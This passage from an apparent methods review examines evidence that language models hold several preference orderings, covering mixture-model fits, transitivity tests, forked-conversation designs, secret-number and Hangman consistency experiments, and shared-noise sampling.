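| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 / 8.64 | 1.00 / 4.14 | 1.00 / 2.75 | 1.00 / 2.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 / 3.29 | 1.00 / 3.08 | 3.12 / 1.13 | 1.00 / 1.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 / 9.24 | 1.00 / 7.71 | 3.49† / 5.77 | 4.86 / 6.33 |
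| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† / 3.93 | 4.48 / 5.51 | 1.88 / 3.79 | 3.03 / 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 / 8.59 | 2.97† / not listed | 1.00 / 1.72 | 1.11 / 0.02 |

(A dagger marks a fit in which the sampling algorithm did not converge properly.)

The shortfalls are averages over all the triples, including the many with no shortfall, so an average of 9 points is a large departure from a single ordering. Qwen 3.6's shortfall of 0.02 points on city populations is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

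For the prediction test, the authors compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the same model with a coin-toss probability, and the mixture of up to five components. They assigned each pair at random to one of five groups, then hid one group at a time, fitted the models to the other 980 pairs and measured the mean squared error on the hidden ones. Each item kept about 39 of its 49 opponents, which left plenty of information about it.

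The mixture matched or beat both single-score models in most cases. It improved most on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. The authors show the gains in a chart but give no figures, so it is hard to say how much a user of the mixture would notice the improvement.

### The case for plural preferences

These results are better evidence for several orderings than a good fit to one menu would be, because components that had only memorised the visible pairs would have done worse on the hidden ones. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as the single-score models. Prompt wording and option order do not explain away the inconsistencies that led to the search for a mixture.

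Such orderings could plausibly come from training, because language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the ratings of many annotators. Chawla and colleagues call the result a "parliament of thoughts", but they mean this only as a description of behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism.

The human data from the Moral Machine serve as a check because these answers do come from many people. The mixture fitted to them has an effective count of 2.57. A component with 59% of the weight favors children and pregnant women, and one with 26% favors doctors, executives and others of high status at their expense. The remaining 15% resembles neither. Averaging the human answers would hide the minority view entirely.

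Gemma 4 31B's single ordering has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the larger human component. The aggregate ranking of Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's, with a correlation of 0.06. Gemma 3's two components are hard to interpret, since one of them ranks pregnant women among those to spare but a child in a stroller among those to sacrifice.

If the orderings are real, two users with the same dilemma could get advice based on opposite priorities, because each gets only one sampled answer. This could happen even if the model's answers look moderate on average.

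### Where the inference is weak

The transitivity test rejects only models that give each item one utility and add noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that no single ordering with noise can explain the answers. They call the rejected family "random utility", in the narrow sense of the term, and list the model of Mazeika and colleagues as a member. But that model gives each outcome its own variance, and the example with standard deviations of 3, 0.2 and 0.2 shows that it can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the test does not rule it out.

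The way letters were assigned to items could also have inflated the shortfalls. The published algorithm draws two letters for each pair once and keeps them for every prompt and both orders. If the experiments followed it literally, a model that tends to pick K over Q would favour the item labelled K in all eight conditions. Because the letters change from pair to pair, this bias would look like intransitivity, even with the prompt and order held fixed. It would not help the mixture predict hidden pairs, though, because the letters could not be predicted from the items.

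Failing the transitivity test doesn't imply having several components. Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine fails the test with an excess of 3.29 points, but the mixture gives it a single component. A single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity whatever its scores, even with the coin toss, so the fitted model can't account for the inconsistency it was meant to explain. The same is true of all eight combinations with a component count of 1.00. One of them, OLMo 3 on half-lives, has the fifth-largest excess in the table. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between excess and component count is only about 0.31. If several orderings were the main cause of the inconsistency, we would expect a stronger correlation.

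Several components need not mean several orderings either. Suppose a model answers half the time with one set of scores and half the time with the same scores multiplied by ten, which leaves the order of the items unchanged. When two items are 1 apart on the smaller scale, the higher-scoring one wins 86.6% of the time, and when they are 2 apart it wins 94.0%. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the 86.6% predicts 97.6% for the wider gap. A mixture of two components would fit better, but both would have the same ranking. The coin-toss term does not fix this, since it only pulls every probability towards one half by the same proportion.

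High counts are the least reliable. OLMo 3 gets 4.86 on city populations and DeepSeek-R1 gets 4.89 on the Moral Machine, both close to the authors' limit of five. Counts that close to the limit mean that the weight is spread almost evenly over all five components, and a higher limit might have produced higher counts. The authors tested their method on artificial data with one, two, three and five components. It recovered the scores almost perfectly with one component and less well with five, where the smaller components had the largest errors. It failed when most answers were equally likely to go either way, and when many components had similar scores. The authors report reliable recovery with up to four components, though the tests they describe did not include four.

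The mixture model itself generated all of this artificial data. The tests therefore show that the method can find several orderings when they exist, but not how many it would report if the data came from something else, such as one ordering with uneven noise.

That possibility looks most likely for city populations. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two components of DeepSeek-R1's mixture, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third, and the main component ranks it 41st of the 50 cities on the list. The authors attribute such patterns to "structured confusion" rather than plural values. That seems right, but a mixture is an awkward way to describe it. If a model's answers vary only in where they place Denver, one ordering with two possible places for Denver is enough to describe them, but the mixture needs a complete second set of 50 scores. If Louisville also had two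 possible places, and the errors about the two cities were unrelated, there would be four combinations and so four components. A third such city would make eight. A count of 4.86 could therefore come from a model with one ranking and unreliable recall of a few cities' populations.

The prediction test gives OLMo's count little support, because the mixture's advantage on this task was small or absent. The authors attribute this to the fits for jokes and city populations having close to one component, but their table lists counts of 1.64 or more in nine of those fourteen cases. So on these two tasks, the method often reports several components that improve prediction little or not at all.

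Even a correct mixture of two orderings may not be the only one that fits the data, because the likelihood depends only on how often each item beat each other item, not on which answers went together. Fishburn's two decks have just two rankings each, yet they give the same choice probabilities for every pair. Limiting the number of components reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The authors acknowledge two of the main gaps. Their analysis does not distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items, and they have not validated the components against anything outside the fit. They suggest comparing the components with the topics of the models' reasoning texts or with activity inside the network.

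### Rivals for the same held-out pairs

The prediction test compared the mixture with only the simplest single-ordering models. Several other models could be tested with the same five groups of held-out pairs, and most have fewer free parameters than a five-component mixture. The parameter counts below are for 50 items.

| Model | Free values | What it would mean if it predicted as well as the mixture |
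|---|---|---|
| One ordering with a flexible curve from gap to probability | 49, plus the curve | Bradley-Terry had the wrong curve |
| One ordering plus a bonus for the first option | 50 | Position effects distorted the pooled answers |
| One ordering with a separate variance for each item | 98 | The model is less certain about some items than others |
| One ordering plus one shared source of noise | 98 | The noise is correlated across items |
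| A separate ordering for each of the four prompts | 196 | The components reflect the wording of the prompt |
| Five orderings with coin tosses | 254 | |

The flexible curve would take little extra work, since the transitivity test already required fitting one. It would show how much of the mixture's advantage comes from the shape of the curve.

A position term matters because the authors fitted the mixture to answers pooled over both orders. Suppose the first position adds 3 to an item's score. If two items' scores differ by 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring item 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, or 55% on average. If they differ by 5, the average is 94%. No Bradley-Terry curve passes through both averages, even though there is only one ordering and the position effect is the same for every pair. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent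 systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes a position term in its model of a language model's choices between ways of running an emergency department. It also compares the model's predictions with a benchmark that uses only which option came first, a comparison that any of these studies could add.

The pooled answers also combine four prompts. If telling a model that it is a comedian changes which jokes it picks, the pooled data are a mixture that the experimenter created by choosing the prompts. The transitivity test treated each prompt separately, but the mixture fit pooled them. Fitting a separate ordering for each prompt would use labels that the researchers already have.

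The transitivity test should have covered uneven noise as a rival explanation. The uneven-noise model has 98 free values and a mixture of two components with coin tosses has 101, so neither would have an advantage from flexibility. If the uneven-noise model predicted held-out comparisons better on city populations and half-lives, that would fit the idea that language models know some facts better than others. On the Moral Machine, the same result would suggest that models are unsure about particular people rather than divided between moral views.

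Correlated noise is harder to dismiss as a technicality, because some versions of it are a kind of plural preference. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) models consumers who differ in how much they care about items' hidden traits. The same idea applies to repeated answers from one language model if the weight on a trait varies from answer to answer. With a trait such as social status, one answer might favour executives strongly, another slightly and a third not at all. The orderings would then form a continuous range instead of a few distinct groups.

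A mixture of two components could imitate that range, with one component at each end. The mixture and the continuous version would differ mainly in their predictions for held-out pairs that include an item in the middle of the trait. If the continuous version predicted better, Chawla and colleagues would still be right that the model's priorities vary, but the number of components would measure only how many points are needed to approximate the range.

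## Choices that share a hidden state

The tests so far use only how often a model gives each answer on each menu, but pairs of answers can show more. Suppose the chooser in the running example draws one of the six rankings and answers the three-letter question twice. Each answer taken alone is A, B or C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whether the chooser keeps its ranking or draws a new one for the second answer. The two answers always agree if it keeps the ranking, but agree with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51, if it draws a new one.

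The second question can also offer a different menu.

| Event | New ranking each time | One ranking kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to the full menu twice | 0.51 | 1 |
| A over B, after choosing A from the full menu | 0.731 | 1 |
| A over B, after choosing B from the full menu | 0.731 | 0 |
| A over B, after choosing C from the full menu | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The last row has equal entries because, with Gumbel noise, the letter in first place carries no information about the order of the other two.

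Joint answers can also distinguish mixtures that give the same choice probabilities on every menu. Fishburn's first deck is half A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. If a chooser uses the same card from this deck to answer "A or B?" and "C or D?", the answers are either A and C or B and D. With the second deck, they are either A and D or B and C. If we know that the chooser uses one of these decks, we can identify which one from a single pair of answers.

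### Why separate sessions cannot show a lasting ranking

Asking the same question in 1,000 separate sessions, each with an independent seed, does not produce informative pairs of answers. The software computes the same scores every time and draws separate random numbers, so the probability of A in one session and B in another is the product of their separate probabilities. Two sessions give the same answer 51% of the time, whatever produced the scores. A ranking stored in the model's weights would be the same in every session, so it could not explain why the answers vary.

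A randomly drawn ranking could last within a session only if something recorded it. A standard language model computes its hidden vectors from the text, so the random number used to sample a token affects later computation only through the token it selects. If two runs have the same text so far, they have the same hidden state and the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from small numerical differences. The record must therefore be in the text, including any reasoning hidden from the user, or in a separate memory that feeds into the prompt.

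### A lasting preference or a repeated answer

Two answers in one conversation can agree because the same hidden preference produced both, or because the model read its first answer before giving the second. Economists face the same problem with people. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, begins by observing that people who have experienced an event, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. One explanation is heterogeneity, which means that people differ in lasting ways the analyst doesn't observe, and the past event only reveals the difference. The other is state dependence, which means that the event itself changes what happens later.

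He explains the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event occurs. If people have urns with different, fixed proportions, a past red draw predicts a future one through heterogeneity alone. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws predict future ones because of state dependence. In another scheme, random replacements change each urn regardless of what the person drew, so past draws still predict future ones, but less well as time passes.

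Heckman applied the distinction to the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, earlier work still predicted current work after he controlled for lasting differences between them. But methods that controlled poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect.

Even a long record of choices does not always distinguish the two explanations. In one case, each person draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and returns each ball with another of the same colour. The probability of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the other case, each person's urn has a fixed proportion of red, and every proportion is equally likely across people. This gives the same probabilities for sequences of any length. Someone who reads only transcripts of a model's answers can face the same ambiguity.

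Dynamic random utility theory characterizes how much dependence between choices can arise from heterogeneity alone. In the model in *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019), utilities may persist or change over time, but past choices do not affect them. In this model, a Republican vote in 2016 predicts one in 2020 because it reveals political views that tend to last.

One of their conditions would be easy to check with a language model. Suppose adding C to the first menu lowers only B's probability, and A keeps its 60%. In any mixture over rankings, the same rankings then put A first in the menu with and without C, so the answers that follow A must have the same probabilities in both cases. Frick and colleagues note that this excludes a "mere exposure effect", in which seeing an option without choosing it affects later behaviour. A language model rereads the first list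 when it answers the second question, so it could easily violate the condition.

A second condition concerns the menus. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) studies joint choices by several people, or by one person at different times. A joint rule is separable, in their terms, if each choice can be thought of as made independently, although a common cause may correlate them. In an example from their 2022 slides, two people each receive a private signal, "high" or "low", and act on it. Each signal is high half the time, but the two signals match 80% of the time. The actions therefore match just as often, although neither person influences the other.

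Separability requires marginality, which means that the probabilities of one choice, averaged over the other, must not depend on the menu for the other. Suppose a model in the running example chooses between A and C, then between A and B. If it keeps one ranking, it picks A in the second question 73.1% of the time overall, just as it would with no first question. If it instead has no lasting ranking and repeats its first answer whenever it can, it picks A over C 88.1% of the time and then picks A again. The rest of the time it picks C, which is not on the second menu, so it chooses afresh. Its overall rate for A over B is then 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.731, or 96.8%, which violates marginality because it is well above 73.1%.

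Asking the same question twice would not have distinguished a model that copies its first answer from one that keeps a ranking, because both produce the same frequencies and repeat their first answer every time. Asking about the full menu first would not have distinguished them either, because the copying model then picks A over B with probability 0.665 + 0.090 × 0.731, which is again 73.1%.

Chambers and colleagues show that passing the marginality test doesn't establish separability either. For an example with limited data, suppose two choosers are each asked either "A or B?" or "C or D?". Each names the first and second option equally often. They always name the same position, unless both are asked "C or D?", when they always name opposite positions. Marginality holds, but no hidden common cause can produce these answers, because matching in the other three combinations would force a match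 in the fourth. *Correlated choice* gives an additional condition that, together with marginality, is sufficient for separability. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) uses "entangled" for the joint choices that make separability difficult to test.

A model could also pass every test of this kind without having drawn a ranking at the start. It could choose each answer with the probability that the mixture over rankings assigns to it given the earlier answers. Its transcripts would then have the same distribution as those of a chooser who kept one ranking. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes this possibility for the game of twenty questions, in which the model answers without first committing to an object. Many objects remain consistent with its answers, and each new answer rules some of them out. To tell such a model from one that has committed to an object, an experimenter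 needs to ask different questions from the same point in the conversation.

### Experiments with secret numbers and words

In several experiments, researchers have asked language models to keep a secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. A scripted reply confirmed that the model had done so, and the next message asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers, at a temperature of 1.

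If a model always holds exactly one number and its answers match that number, its ten probabilities of "Yes" must sum to 1, however often it picks each number. Seven of the models never answered "Yes", so their sum was 0. Among the others, the sum was 0.205 for o3-Mini, 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

A sum far from 1 rules out an honest report of one hidden number, but a sum near 1 is only weak evidence of one. A model with no hidden number that says yes to each of ten numbers 10% of the time would also score exactly 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20, so the good result for ten numbers was probably a coincidence. A strong tendency to answer "No" could also hide a number that the model would have named if asked directly.

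Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) forked actual conversations in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In one of their two games, the model hosts Hangman and must choose a secret word. A simple program guesses letters for four turns, and then the experimenters copy the conversation into separate branches. One branch asks for the word. Each of the others asks whether the secret is a particular word, drawn from five candidates that fit the clues so far and include the word revealed in the first branch. A run counts as consistent only if the model confirms the revealed word, rejects the other four and has not given the secret away earlier. In the second game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness.

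The table shows what percentage of 50 runs were consistent at a temperature of 0.3. In the "discarded" columns, the software deleted the model's private reasoning after each turn.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
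| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

Keeping the reasoning made the Hangman hosts far more consistent. A short private note, which the model rewrote every turn, also worked, with scores of 76% to 100%. We would expect this if a random choice can last only when some text records it. The results for the illness game are harder to interpret because Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness, which counts as a failure even if the model never switched to a different one.

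Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined and answer consistently with a fixed one. The theorem is too strong as worded, because a host that always plays the word "apple" needs only the public conversation and answers consistently while the guesser still has many possible words. The proof does rule out, for such an agent, a secret that could have been different after the same public conversation, and a randomly drawn ranking would be such a secret.

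Long conversations give some idea of how consistent a model's answers are. In another of the games that Huang and colleagues ran, the model thinks of an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average before its answers ruled out every object on the experimenters' list, and it completed 13.5% of trials without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the model not having stored an object. But when they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen, it still contradicted itself in 79% of trials. Also giving it the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on reduced this only to 72.5%. Mistakes in the comparisons must therefore explain many of the failures.

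These experiments are about numbers, words, illnesses and objects, and none measures what a model prefers. Many of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

### Forking a conversation before the first answer

The same method could test for lasting preferences. The experimenter asks a model to reason about a kind of choice, such as how to weigh return against risk, without naming an option. Each sampled text then becomes the start of several branches. The experimenter asks one question in each branch, with a separate random seed, and no branch contains an answer from another.

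Take the earlier example of two equally common texts, with A chosen 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. Two branches from the same text agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Branches from two separately sampled texts agree half the time. In general, if $p_a(r)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after text $r$, the difference is

$$\text{agreement within texts} - \text{agreement between texts} = \sum_a \operatorname{Var}\big(p_a(r)\big)$$

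where the variance is over the texts that the model writes. In the example, each of the two answers contributes 0.16, which gives 0.32. If the texts have no effect on the answers, the difference is zero. With 200 texts and two branches from each, the agreement within texts has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.32 would be easy to see.

Agreement between branches on one question shows only that the text makes a particular answer to that question more likely. Testing for a preference requires branches with different options. One branch might offer the two portfolios that the text discusses, while another offers two that it never mentions. If branches from the same text tend to agree on the safer portfolio, the text has produced a priority that carries over to new choices. A mistake about one portfolio's return would affect choices involving that portfolio but should have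 little effect on the others.

The branches can also be used to measure state dependence. Suppose the branches agree 82% of the time, but agreement rises to 95% when the model answers both questions in one conversation. The extra 13 percentage points come from something in the first exchange. The experimenter can then write a randomly chosen first answer into the transcript and see how much the second answer changes. Heckman could not run this kind of experiment because he had no way to randomly assign work histories to the women in his data.

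In this design, the experimenter still has to cut off each text before it names an option, and models are difficult to test if their provider hides or discards their reasoning. If the experimenter writes the personas or texts, any variation between them comes from the experimenter. Only texts sampled from the model with a single prompt show how much the model varies on its own.

### Shared noise can imitate a preference

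The branches need independent seeds because shared random numbers can also make answers agree. Suppose we ask the three-letter question in every branch, and the text doesn't affect the scores. If branches from the same text share a seed and different texts have different seeds, two branches from the same text always agree, while two from different texts agree 51% of the time. Agreement would be 49 percentage points higher within texts than between them, even though the model has only one set of scores.

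Some researchers share noise on purpose. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, wanted a model to give similar replies to different wordings of the same question. Their method is Gumbel-max sampling with the same noise for both prompts. If the prompts give option $k$ probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, both answers are $k$ with probability

$$P(\text{both } k) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne k} \max\left(\frac{p_i}{p_k}, \frac{q_i}{q_k}\right)}$$

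This is a rearrangement of their first theorem. It follows from the softmax proof, because $k$ is chosen under both prompts exactly when its noise exceeds each rival's noise by more than the larger of that rival's two leads over $k$. Suppose one prompt gives A, B and C the usual probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two answers agree 42% of the time if they are sampled independently and 82% of the time if they share noise, which is as often as the branches agree in the two-text example. Sharing the noise doesn't change either prompt's probabilities.

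In longer replies, the same word may appear at different positions, so using separate noise values for each position would miss some of the possible similarity between replies. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore reuse noise values across positions. After choosing each token, the sampler draws a new value for that token and keeps the others. The tokens it didn't choose are more likely to have had low noise, so it rescales their values to remove this bias. De Mijolla and colleagues prove that each reply then has the same probability as under ordinary sampling.

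They tested the method on 300 questions and their paraphrases at a temperature of 1, using another model to score how similar the two replies were in meaning. With recycled noise, the average score rose from 72.0 to 80.9 for Mistral 7B and from 71.2 to 80.1 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Scores rose less for chat models, from 85.6 to 87.4 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and from 86.3 to 88.6 for Llama 2 Chat.

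A second test is closer to a study of preferences. It used each of 100 sets of noise to answer 20 different coding questions with Mistral 7B, and measured how often the replies to two questions with the same noise had the same style. Agreement on whether a reply started directly with code rose from 0.50 under independent sampling to 0.73 with shared noise. By the variance formula, the rate of starting with code had a standard deviation of about 0.34 across the sets of noise, as it would if half of them produced replies starting with code 84% of the time and the other half 16%.

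All the replies in this experiment came from the same weights, though someone who saw only the replies might infer a population of writers with different habits. De Mijolla and colleagues write that the noise encodes "relative preferences between tokens" and compare it to the preferences and mannerisms of individual people. But the habits disappear if the software draws new noise for each question. They are lasting preferences only in the sense that the model and the stored noise together behave consistently.

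### What the same run would have produced

Ravfogel and colleagues also use shared noise to ask what an edited model would have written in a particular run. They place such questions at the third level of a hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level covers patterns in data, the second covers the effects of changing a system, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if the system had been changed.

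To answer for an existing text, the researchers have to infer the noise that could have produced it. Suppose a model with the running example's scores answered B. The winning total is independent of which letter wins, so a program can draw it from its usual distribution and assign it to B. The program then draws totals for A and C, keeping them below B's. Subtracting the original scores from these totals gives noise values consistent with the answer. Adding this noise to the edited model's scores gives one possible counterfactual answer, and repeating the procedure gives a distribution of such answers.

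The distribution depends on the sampler. Suppose the edit changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we ask what would have replaced the original B.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Inverse transform, same number, letters in the order A, B, C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Inverse transform, same number, letters in the order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
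| New random numbers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The four methods differ only in how they pair original answers with new ones, and we can't learn the pairing from separate runs of the two models. The first row describes what the software would have done if it used Gumbel-max sampling. If we don't know how the software drew its tokens, choosing that row is an assumption.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and found that edits meant to change a narrow feature, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. Even without the Gumbel assumption, a changed completion means that the edit altered the probabilities at some step, because the same noise and the same probabilities would have produced the same text. But how many completions change, and what replaces them, depends on the assumed sampler.

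The earlier example of removing C from the menu is another case. With inverse-transform sampling and the letters in the order A, B, C, about 27% of the runs that answered B would have switched to A, but with Gumbel-max sampling none would have.
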